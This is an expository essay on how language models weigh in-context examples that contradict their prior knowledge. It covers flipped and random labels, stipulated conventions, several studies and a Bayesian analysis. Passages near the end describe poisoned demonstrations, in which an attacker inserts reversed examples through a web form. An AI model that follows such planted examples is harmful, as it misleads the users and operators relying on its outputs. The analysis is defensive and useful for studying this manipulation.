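# When in-context examples should override what a model already knows

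## In-context examples and prior knowledge

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. People usually give a trained model a task by describing it in the prompt, the text the model receives. The description can include worked examples. If the prompt contains several reviews, each followed by a label, the model will normally label the next review in the same way. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The model adapts to the task using material in the prompt, and its weights don't change. Most examples agree with what the model learned in training. When they don't, the model must follow the examples, keep to what it learned, or point out the disagreement.

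In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) use a prompt in which each line has a short sentence, an arrow and a label. A complaint about cold soup and a rude waiter is labeled "bar", and a description of a lovely evening with friends is labeled "foo". After a dozen such lines, the prompt ends with a remark about a place the writer would not go back to, followed by an arrow but no label. The model supplies "bar". Nothing in its training linked "bar" to bad meals, so the association must come from the prompt.

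Each pair of sentence and label is a demonstration, or in-context example. Each demonstration counts as one shot, so this is a 12-shot prompt. A prompt that contains only an instruction is zero-shot. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in GPT-3's input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The demonstrations were other questions, so they did not supply the answers to the ones being tested. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training. The difference matters when the demonstrations contradict the training, because a model that can only recognise familiar tasks will have trouble with an unfamiliar rule.

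In the foo/bar case, Gao and Gao traced the process inside three models of three to four billion parameters. They followed it through attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence onto the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy out the labels that match. The heads store little besides the class. In one model, on a set of prompts with six demonstrations, replacing a sentence with another of the same class left the answer almost unchanged, while replacing it with one of the opposite class cut the odds of the right label by a factor of about 18. In another of the three models, that factor was only about 1.3.

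Unlike "foo" and "bar", ordinary label words have meanings that can conflict with the demonstrations. A model's prior is what it would answer, and how confidently, without the demonstrations, and a zero-shot prompt reveals it. Priors differ greatly in strength from task to task. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, without any demonstrations. The model classified 90.4% of one collection of film reviews correctly, but was right 40.6% of the time when asked whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing.

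A prior about reviews combines the judgement that a review is favourable with the convention of labelling favourable reviews "positive". Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed that models handle these in sequence, first solving the task and then translating the solution into the prompt's label words. They found support for this in several open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Gao and Gao add that when the labels are meaningful words, the heads they identified carry the influence of the demonstrations, while the words' own meaning influences the output by some other route.

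### The eight reviews

Suppose a user pastes in eight product reviews, each followed by a one-word label. The four favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and the four unfavourable ones "positive". For example, a review of a kettle that boils fast and looks lovely is labelled "negative". The user then adds a ninth review, from the delighted owner of a desk lamp, and asks for its label, with no other instructions.

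The answer "negative" is defensible. All eight demonstrations follow the same rule, and users can define labels as they like. A user who wanted ordinary sentiment labels would have had little need for examples, since the model could already assign those labels. The rule is also less strange than it looks. In medical screening, a positive result means that the condition is present, and a team screening reviews for faulty products might well mark complaints "positive".

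"Positive" is equally defensible, because the words have a settled meaning and whoever reads the finished labels will probably assume it. The perfect consistency of the eight labels is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because a single mistake, such as swapping two codes in a spreadsheet, would produce exactly this pattern. Even careful people make such mistakes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a code change at OpenAI that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the score that training increases. The same bug reversed a penalty that affected how natural the text stayed, so the model wrote natural language with the worst possible sentiment rather than gibberish that would have made the error obvious.

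One sentence from the user would settle whether the examples should override what the model already knows. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* advises developers to always put clear instructions beside their examples, because a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of a model's output, and recommends varying them for much the same reason. This is sound advice, but many prompts will come from people who have not followed it.

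A model that answers "negative" here overrides its prior, meaning that it applies the mapping in the demonstrations where the prior gives a different answer. A deference policy is a rule for when to override, when to keep to the prior, and when to ask or flag the conflict. The model can flag the conflict and still answer, for example by labeling the lamp review "negative" and adding that the labels are the reverse of their usual meaning.

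### Flipped, unrelated, random and noisy labels

The user's labels are flipped, meaning systematically swapped. Experimenters use several other arrangements, and results from one do not necessarily apply to another. Here is how they look when applied to the same eight reviews.

| Arrangement | Labels on the eight reviews | Information in the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Favourable "negative", unfavourable "positive" | A consistent rule that contradicts the prior |
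| Unrelated labels | Favourable "foo", unfavourable "bar" | A consistent rule on which the prior has no bearing |
| Random labels | A coin toss decides each one | None; about four are right by luck |
| Label noise | The usual labels, with one or two wrong by accident | The usual rule, imperfectly applied |

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023) reports experiments with unrelated and flipped labels. Unrelated labels test whether a model can learn a mapping from the examples when the label words give no help. Flipped labels test whether it will learn a mapping that contradicts what it already knows. The large models in the study learned the flipped mapping, but the small ones mostly did not.

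Label noise is common. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, attribute it to the subjective judgement of labellers and to ambiguous texts, such as a review that praises a camera but complains about its battery. They simulated noise by corrupting between 10% and 50% of the labels. When there are only two labels, 50% noise is equivalent to random labelling, and 100% noise is equivalent to flipping every label. Flipped labels differ from very noisy ones because anyone who knows that a set is flipped can recover every correct label from it, while random labels give no information about the correct ones. Random labelling would reverse all eight of the user's labels only once in 256 attempts on average, so the reversal was almost certainly systematic.

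These definitions do not depend on motive. A demonstration that someone inserts or alters to make the model answer wrongly is called a poisoned demonstration, and it may follow any of the patterns above.

### The random-label experiments

For a time, the best-known evidence suggested that the labels in demonstrations hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They ran each model in two ways, scoring either the possible labels given the input or the input given each label. The standard prompt had 16 demonstrations, with either correct labels or labels drawn at random. Demonstrations with correct labels generally beat having no demonstrations, but random labels did nearly as well. Compared with correct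 labels, they lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Min and colleagues tested what the demonstrations contribute by changing or removing parts of them. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model scored labels directly. When the demonstrations contained only inputs or only labels, the model did about as well as with no demonstrations, or worse. They concluded that a model takes the format, the set of possible labels and the type of text from its examples, and may rely on its prior for the connection between input and label. If so, the model would learn from the eight reviews that its task is to sort reviews and that the permitted answers are "positive"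 and "negative". It would then ignore the user's reversal and call the lamp review "positive".

The experiment bears less directly on the eight reviews than it may seem, because random labels do not consistently contradict the prior, and with two classes about half of them are correct. A model that sticks to its prior when the labels are random is behaving sensibly. Min and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which every label was wrong, on fewer models and datasets. In three of four set-ups, the all-wrong demonstrations kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct ones. In the fourth, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification. Min and colleagues also acknowledged that their averages hid some variation. On one financial dataset, for example, random labels alone lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points.

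Later work found the account incomplete. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reported a gap of up to 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels on one hate-speech dataset. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), Kossen, Gal and Rainforth found that random labels almost always worsened a model's predicted probabilities, even where its accuracy barely changed.

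Part of the original finding still holds. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named two abilities that had been confused. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from how the demonstrations look and applying prior knowledge to it. Task learning means acquiring a new mapping from the demonstration pairs. Random labels allow only task recognition, so a model can do well with them and still be able to learn a new mapping when the pairs contain one.

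The claim that models take their set of possible answers from the demonstrations has also held up, even when the correct answer is not among them. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reproduced the random-label result and then tested six models with at most eight billion parameters and no instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). When all eight demonstrations had the same label, the wrong one for the test item, accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model, against 51% to 86% with a balanced set. When the labels were assorted nonsense words, four of the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct ordinary word. Liu also tested instruction-tuned models, which lost 52 to 87 points on the bare prompt, though putting the prompt into chat format cut the loss to 18 for one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The figures are therefore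 a poor guide to the large assistants of 2026, but they show that "the labels barely matter" was never a safe summary, even for small models.

### Two opposite errors

On the ninth review, a model can err by answering "positive" to a user who has a legitimate new rule, or "negative" to a user who swapped the labels by mistake. *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting biomedical information, measures two similar failures. Over-reliance on the model's own knowledge is the share of questions it gets wrong without context that it still gets wrong when given correct context. Vulnerability to misleading context is the share of questions it gets right without context that it gets wrong when given incorrect context.

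The truth about a drug is the same whoever asks, but the right label for the lamp review depends on what the user meant, and two users with opposite intentions can send the same prompt. Suppose one in five people who send the eight reviews intends the reversal. A model that always follows its demonstrations serves that fifth and fails everybody else, while one that never follows them fails only that fifth but ignores every user with a real rule to convey. Either error is easy to eliminate if one accepts the other in full, but a deference policy must limit both.

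A model can also follow neither its examples nor its prior knowledge consistently. Krishna Kumar gave the Llama model eight film reviews with inverted labels and an instruction that plainly asked for the sentiment. With eight correctly labelled reviews, the model had been right 92.5% of the time. With the inverted ones, it gave the ordinary label 47.4% of the time and the inverted label 52.6% of the time. About half of its labels would therefore have been wrong whether the user had inverted the examples deliberately or by mistake.

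## What contradictory examples can mean

Before a model decides whether to follow the eight reviews, it has to work out what they are evidence of. A user who supplies contradictory examples may be setting a convention (such as a deliberate labelling rule), claiming a fact, pointing to evidence in the input, showing a pattern of conduct, or making a mistake (such as a slip in a spreadsheet). Following the examples commits the model to something different in each case, so the weight it should give its prior also differs.

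### Five readings

A convention sets what words or symbols mean during a task. House codes, label names and the rules of an invented game are all conventions. If the eight reviews set one, a model that labels the lamp review "negative" is only using the word in the user's sense. The label implies nothing about the lamp, or about what other people mean by "negative".

A user can also claim a fact through examples. Suppose a prompt with the heading "Capital cities" pairs Canada with Toronto, Turkey with Istanbul and Brazil with São Paulo, and then asks about Morocco. A model that follows the pattern will answer "Casablanca" and so misinform the user, because the capital of Morocco is Rabat.

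Other examples show the model where to look for the answer. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is asked to count the visible legs in a picture of a three-legged peacock. It answers "2", as it would for any peacock. The user can first show it pictures of a five-legged dog with the answer "5" and a two-legged parrot with the answer "2". The first answer contradicts what the model knows about dogs, but it is true of the picture. Following these examples means reporting what the next picture contains.

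Examples of conduct show a model how to act. A shop's prompt might include six past replies to customers, each promising a full refund before anyone has checked the order. The replies may contain no false statements, but a model that imitates them is spending the shop's money, so it has to consider whether the shop would want that. Attackers exploit this tendency to imitate by supplying examples of harmful conduct.

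Finally, the examples may be a mistake, as when the user has swapped two codes in a spreadsheet of reviews. A model that follows them repeats an error that the user would correct on noticing it. Someone who sincerely believes that Casablanca is the capital of Morocco is mistaken about the world, whereas this user knows which reviews are favourable but has given examples that don't show what they meant.

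### Why a convention cannot be false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that a stipulative definition gives a term a meaning with no commitment to agree with earlier use. A descriptive definition also aims to fit existing usage, so a poor fit counts against it. If the user of the eight reviews is stipulating, it is no objection that "negative" normally describes an unfavourable review, because the stipulation makes no claim about normal usage.

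The model's prior about word meanings is still relevant to whether the user is stipulating a new meaning. Most people who write "negative" mean what everyone else means by it, and a model should take that into account when deciding whether the examples reflect a convention or a mistake. Once it has good reason to settle on a convention, it should not let the same prior pull it towards "positive", because that would count the same consideration twice.

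A model applying the reversed labels still needs its other knowledge. For example, it must recognise that the owner of the lamp is pleased. It can also make mistakes under the user's rule, such as labelling an angry complaint "negative".

Programming offers an unusually clear case because a computer follows whatever definitions the programmer sets. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested language models on Python code that began with the line `len, print = print, len`, which swaps the names of two built-in functions so that `len` prints and `print` measures length. The large models favored a continuation that used the names in their usual senses. This was an error, because the resulting program would not work as intended.

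*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reported a similar weakness in a task called Redefine. The prompt gave a common symbol or word a new meaning and then asked a simple question that depended on it. The smallest model in every series did better than chance, but in more than half of the series, the largest did no better than chance. A later study found the opposite trend. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, redefined familiar Mandarin nouns and had nine models translate sentences containing them into English. In all four families where they compared two sizes, the larger model adopted the new meanings more often.

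Examples can't change facts the way they can set a convention. If a prompt listed a hundred countries with their largest cities under the heading "Capital cities", the capital of Morocco would still be Rabat, not Casablanca. Examples can be evidence about a fact, though, because governments occasionally move their capitals and a user may have newer information than the model. The model then has to judge how reliable the examples are, which it doesn't need to do for a convention.

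A convention is still open to criticism. *On Stipulation*, a philosophical account of how people introduce meanings, argues that others can always object to a stipulation and may defeat it. A colleague who has to read the finished spreadsheet could fairly complain that the reversed labels will mislead everyone. That is a good reason for a model to mention the reversal, but not to ignore what the user asked for.

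### Cases on the boundary

A small change in the prompt can turn a false claim into a harmless rule. Without the heading "Capital cities", the pairs of countries and cities all fit the rule "name the largest city", so "Casablanca" is the right answer for Morocco.

A clinic's diagnostic codes are harder to classify, because staff may use them as a convention while outside readers take them as claims of fact. Suppose a clinic shows a model eight visit notes, with "N" beside every confirmed infection and "P" beside every clear result. If the letters stand for "negative" and "positive", they look inverted. But the clinic may use N for "needs treatment" and P for "passed", in which case a model that corrected them would corrupt the records. The model should follow the codes within the clinic if it has grounds to think they are deliberate. However, a hospital doctor who receives a record with "P"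 beside an infection test will wrongly take it to mean that the patient is infected. To prevent this, the model can follow the codes and also write out each finding in words, or warn the clinic if the format leaves no room for that.

Now suppose the codes are E10 and E11, which stand for type 1 and type 2 diabetes in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. If the clinic's examples swap them on a form for an insurer, the examples are wrong, however consistent they are. The clinic has no authority to change what the codes mean, and the insurer will read them according to ICD-10. Whether a user can set a convention therefore depends partly on who else uses it and what authority the user has.

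Examples that establish facts about a fictional world apply only to questions about that world, even within a single conversation. In a game, the examples might establish that salt water cures fevers. A player who asks what the healer should give the prince wants the game's answer. If the same player then asks what to give a feverish child at home, the examples don't apply, and a model that still recommended salt water could harm the child.

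### Cues that separate the readings

An explicit instruction is usually the best guide to what the user means, but a model may still fail to follow it. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested a problem much like the eight reviews, but without the ambiguity. They gave no examples and told five Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, to return the opposite of a text's sentiment. They then measured how often each model still gave the ordinary label for film reviews it could classify correctly under an ordinary instruction. The smallest model did so for 93.6% of these reviews and the largest for 8.6%. A nine-billion-parameter model failed about half the time on average, but its failure rate varied greatly with the wording of the instruction.

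Wording also mattered in the translation experiment by Wu and colleagues. One prompt stated that the Mandarin word for "programmer" means "apple", and the models then translated sentences about ripeness or employment. The share of translations that used only the new meaning depended on how the prompt introduced it:

| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | New meaning used |
|---|---|
| Use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5% |
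| A bare dictionary entry | 82.0% |
| A word in a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5% |
| A rule in a language game | 71.7% |
| Ignore any newly created rule | 59.7% |

Seven of the nine models used the new meaning more than half the time even when told to ignore it. That instruction was slightly awkward because it didn't identify the definition that followed as one of the "newly created" rules. GPT-5.5 seems to have had no trouble with it once it could reason before answering. Its use of the unwanted meaning fell from 29.1% to zero, while it still used the new meaning more than 99% of the time under the other four introductions. With reasoning on, two Qwen3 models instead adopted the new meaning almost every time, even when told not to. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving unsuitable definitions out of the prompt.

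When the prompt said "may mean" instead of "means", the models used the new meaning less often overall (57.3% of the time, down from 75.1%), and the drop was largest in sentences that suited the familiar meaning. This was a sensible response, because a tentative definition should leave more to the context.

Sometimes the user's own usage undercuts an instruction. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". The model then favoured "letter" when completing a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 ordered word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%. But one intervening sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way flipped the preference back. Such sentences had little effect without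 a prior redefinition. It is hard to call the reversal plainly wrong, because a user who redefines "letter" as mouse and then keeps writing "mouse" leaves some doubt about whether the new rule applies.

Consistency across the examples helps to distinguish a rule from scattered errors, though not from a systematic mistake, and how much weight it deserves depends on the probability of each explanation. Even perfectly consistent examples may fit more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) used examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well, and found that GPT-3 models strongly preferred sentiment to superficial features like punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label words could shift a model towards the other feature, but a strong initial bias was difficult to overcome. The eight reviews are ambiguous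 in the same way. "Negative" might mean "favourable" or "no reply needed", and only a case that separates the two, such as a glowing review that ends with a question, would show which.

An odd example is much better evidence that the user is joking, writing fiction or mistaken when it makes a factual claim than when it shows a convention. A warehouse's shelf codes, for instance, don't have to make sense, so an odd code is only weak evidence of an error.

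The question alone may determine whether examples should override what a model already knows. If a picture shows a three-legged peacock, "How many legs are visible in this picture?" and "How many legs does a peacock have?" have different answers, and no number of examples should make a model confuse them.

### Telling a model which source to use

If the question determines which source a model should use, a good model should switch sources when the question changes. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested this in *Task Matters*, using passages of text instead of demonstrations, so their results apply most directly to examples that make factual claims. They asked six models the same questions in several wordings and kept the answers that each model gave consistently. They then prepared passages that agreed with an answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. Suppose a model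 consistently answers that a boulder from an asteroid caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible contradiction might attribute the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one might attribute them to a dance party.

The same material then appeared in different tasks. In one, the model only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question, which required no knowledge. In another, it was told to answer from the passage alone, and in a third, to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. In two more tasks, it had to report both sides of a disagreement.

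Contradiction made little difference to copying. In the other tasks it lowered every model's performance, and the models kept using the source they had been told to ignore. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with the model. When the task was to ignore the passage, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Adding an explanation of why the contradictory answer was right generally helped models that had to use the passage and hurt models that had to ignore it.

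More forceful instructions did not change this pattern. Sun and colleagues tested three levels of forcefulness on two small models, from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". One of the models, OLMo2-7B, did much worse overall with the strongest wording.

The task behind the 33.7% figure counted an answer as right if it repeated the model's earlier answer, so the fall measures failure to follow instructions. The questions came from collections that accept more than one answer, and some of the answers GPT-5.2 switched to may have been good. A user who wanted the model to learn from the passage would have welcomed the change.

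Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that earlier studies disagreed about how readily models defer to a document because they tested three different situations. If a model sees only a document and a question, its answer should depend mainly on the document's quality. If the model has already committed to an answer, the result should depend mainly on how well it knows the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that should outweigh everything else.

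Jeripity Venkata tested the proposal on five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. To create a prior commitment, the conversation included the model's earlier answer as its previous turn. In a further test with 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the model which source to trust. The table shows how often each model repeated the wrong answer.

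| Model | Sentence shown alone | After committing to its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models almost always did. The instruction made the largest difference for every model except DeepSeek V3, which gave the sentence's answer less often after committing to its own answer than when told to use its own knowledge. After committing, it also gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. Familiarity mattered as the proposal predicts. After committing to an answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the wrong one for 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about well-known ones. Gemini hardly varied.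 The claim about document quality is less secure, because it rests on a comparison of earlier studies and Jeripity Venkata did not vary quality directly.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a strong model can ignore a document on request. GPT-5.5 almost always did so, while GPT-5.2 usually failed when the contradiction was plausible. The studies used different tests as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, and the wrong answer was another name picked at random, so it was occasionally as implausible as an Assyrian king being the father of a modern politician. Sun and colleagues used whole passages with credible rival answers. An instruction to ignore the examples may therefore work well against crude errors but poorly against convincing ones, which users are more likely to need protection from.

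### Examples that direct a model to the picture

The examples should clearly override the prior in the case of the three-legged peacock. Wang and colleagues at Princeton University studied this case to find out why vision-language models, which take images as well as text, so often miss what is unusual in a picture. The models may be unable to detect the unusual detail, or they may detect it but answer from their prior. If demonstrations alone correct the error, the models must already have been able to detect the detail.

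They built five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces and saying where one object is relative to another. The main test had 650 ordinary images and 510 that violated expectations, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. In the unusual images, they changed only the property being tested. They made the ordinary images with the same image generator so that a model could not tell the two kinds apart by style. Two people who did not know the intended answers checked every image. The demonstrations mixed both kinds where possible and balanced the possible answers, so a model could not improve just by favouring a common one.

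Demonstrations helped more with images that violated expectations than with ordinary ones, so they taught more than the format of the answers. With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model in the study, rose by 27.2 points on the unusual images and by 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. A 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unusual images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. The smallest versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the unusual images. Five models of around 30 billion parameters, from different families, all improved overall.

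Wang and colleagues also blocked the parts of the image representation that encoded the expected answer, such as those corresponding to "peacock" rather than to legs. Without any demonstrations, this raised the 32-billion-parameter model's leg-counting accuracy by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of other image parts at random did not help as much. The model evidently had usable information about the legs, but its knowledge of peacocks, which is true but not what the question was about, was interfering.

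Even here, the demonstrations lowered the largest model's leg-counting accuracy on ordinary images by 6.3 points, while raising it by 29.4 points on unusual ones. If errors on both kinds matter equally, the demonstrations help overall only when more than about 18% of the images are unusual, so someone who sorts ordinary wildlife photographs would do better without them.

Wang and colleagues attribute that loss to the model's weakness at counting. Demonstrations helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. A separate test used 8 to 16 plain shapes, so knowledge of animals could not interfere. The benefit of demonstrations was erratic, and with 10 and 15 shapes they lowered accuracy. Examples can direct a model to a skill it already has, but a handful will not make a poor skill reliable. A model may therefore correctly identify the task as counting what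 is in the picture, but miscount and do worse on an ordinary animal than if it had relied on its prior.

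## How many examples should overturn a prior

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer if we can specify how likely each explanation of the examples was beforehand and how well it predicts them. For the eight reviews, we can compare just two explanations: the user wants favourable reviews marked either "positive" (standard labels) or "negative" (swapped labels). In both cases, each label independently has a 5% chance of being a mistake. If one user in a thousand wants swapped labels, the prior odds of a swap are 1 to 999.

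### The calculation in log odds

Let D stand for the examples. P(swapped) is the probability of a swap before the model has seen D, and P(swapped | D) is the probability afterwards. P(D | swapped) is the probability that a user who wanted swapped labels would produce exactly these examples. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(swapped | D) = P(D | swapped) × P(swapped) / P(D)

The same rule holds for standard labels. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(D), the overall probability of the examples, which is hard to calculate:

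P(swapped | D) / P(standard | D) = [P(swapped) / P(standard)] × [P(D | swapped) / P(D | standard)]

The first bracket contains the prior odds and the second the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the examples than the other. A flipped label has a probability of 0.95 under swapped labels and 0.05 under standard ones, so it multiplies the odds by 19. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. If e is the error rate, n the number of flipped labels and m the number of ordinary ones, then:

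log odds of a swap = ln(1/999) + (n − m) × ln((1 − e)/e)

The sum starts at −6.91. With an error rate of 0.05, each flipped label adds ln 19, about 2.94, and each ordinary label subtracts the same amount.

| Flipped labels, with no ordinary ones | Log odds of a swap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1 | −3.96 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −1.02 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4.87 | 0.99 |

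Three examples can make a hypothesis the most likely one even when the prior odds against it are a thousand to one. Its probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply, although each example adds the same amount to the log odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) also adds up log odds to describe real language models, but finds that later examples add less than earlier ones. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona et al., 2025) attributes most departures from ideal Bayesian updating to poor priors.

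### Why a mixed set is different

This calculation depends only on the difference between n and m, so six flipped labels and two ordinary ones give a swap the same 0.99 probability as four flipped labels alone. That can't be right, because a user with a swapped rule and a 5% error rate would make exactly two slips in eight only about one time in twenty. The swap gets such a high probability because the only alternative in the calculation, a user of standard labels who slipped six times, is far less likely.

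The calculation needs a third explanation, "labels assigned at random", under which each label has a 0.5 chance of being flipped. In this example, the priors are 0.989 for standard labels, 0.001 for swapped labels and 0.010 for random ones. Each explanation's new probability is its prior times the probability of the examples under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products for all three. For eight flipped labels out of eight, the products are 0.989 × 0.05⁸, 0.001 × 0.95⁸ and 0.010 × 0.5⁸. The new probability of swapped labels is 94%.

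| Flipped labels out of eight | Standard | Swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Two ordinary labels are enough to make the swap improbable, even though three-quarters of the labels still support it. A flipped label raises the log odds of swapped over random labels by only ln(0.95/0.5), or 0.64, while an ordinary label lowers them by ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.30, so it takes nearly four flipped labels to offset one ordinary one. Short runs are also less convincing, since four flipped labels out of four gave the swap a probability of 0.99 when there were two explanations but give it only 0.56 when there are three.

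A mixed set therefore suggests careless labelling rather than a new rule. With six flipped labels out of eight, a program that only predicted the user's next label would give "negative" a probability of about 52%, because the next label is probably random too. But random labels aren't evidence of what the user wants, so a model that is trying to help should fall back on the ordinary meaning, call the lamp review "positive" and mention that the examples are inconsistent.

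### An attacker who imitates a sincere user

Eight flipped labels make a swap likely, but the user may not have made it. An attacker could, for example, use a web form that sends reviews to the model to insert reversed examples, so that complaints count as praise. If the attacker labels reviews exactly as a sincere user with a reversed rule would, including the 5% error rate, any set of examples is equally probable under both explanations. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the examples don't change the odds of an attacker versus a sincere user.

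If attackers are behind one in ten swapped sets, then after eight flipped labels the probability is 0.85 that the user is sincere, 0.09 that the user is an attacker and 0.06 that the labels are random. As flipped labels accumulate, the probability of random labelling approaches zero and the probability of a sincere user approaches 0.90 but cannot exceed it.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the same impasse in statistics. If half of a data set is real and the other half looks identical except that its average has shifted, no analysis of the data can reveal which half is real. A learner can still produce a short list of answers that includes a good one, then use a small set of verified data to choose between them. The number of verified items it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. With two candidates, one label that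 certainly came from the user would nearly settle the choice, because it would shift the odds by a factor of 19. However, the learner can only choose from the answers on its list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced inaccurate lists and therefore inaccurate final answers.

Insistence doesn't help either if an attacker can be just as insistent. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to pressure from users, assumes in its model that a stronger appeal makes an agent more willing to concede but no better at telling whether the user is right.

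Only a fact that is more probable under one explanation than the other can change the odds, and here that means a fact about the source of the examples. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of sincerity, and an attacker's examples are nine times as likely as a sincere user's to come through the web form. Learning that these examples came through the form makes the odds even. The stakes instead affect how probable sincerity has to be before the model should act on it.

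### Examples that share a cause

Multiplying by 19 for each flipped label is valid only if labelling errors are independent. Under that assumption, the two-way calculation treats eight flipped labels as a factor of about 17 billion in favour of a deliberate swap. But a user who accidentally exchanges two codes in a spreadsheet reverses every label at once. If one in a thousand users who want standard labels makes this mistake, eight flipped labels are only about a thousand times as probable when the user intends a swap as when the user wants standard labels.

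That factor almost exactly cancels the prior odds of 1 to 999, so the probability that the user meant the swap is about one half. More examples from the same spreadsheet won't change it. The factor is already 992 after four flipped labels, and it can never exceed 1,000, which is one divided by the probability that a single mistake reversed all the labels. After that, the probability depends on how often users want reversed labels compared with how often they reverse them by accident.

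Copies cause a similar problem. If the eight reviews are two reviews pasted four times each, they should count as two examples, and the probability of a swap is 0.27 on the original assumptions. Independent sources strengthen the evidence. Suppose two people who have never discussed the task label four reviews each, and all eight labels are flipped. This could be an accident only if both people exchanged the codes. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the factor in favour of a deliberate rule is close to a million, and the probability of a swap is 0.999. But if both worked from the same misprinted instructions, they count as little more than one source.

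Philosophers have studied this problem in the case of testimony, where a listener has to judge both a claim and the person making it. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two models. In one, by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. Suppose the chance of each is one half, and the source says that a country has moved its capital. If the claim is true, the probability of the report is 0.75 (0.5 from a reliable source and 0.25 from a lucky guess). If it is false, the probability is 0.25, so the report triples the odds. Two independent reports would multiply the odds by 9, but two from the same source multiply them by only 5, because both depend on whether that source is reliable. If an unreliable source repeats its first answer instead of guessing again, the factor stays at 3.

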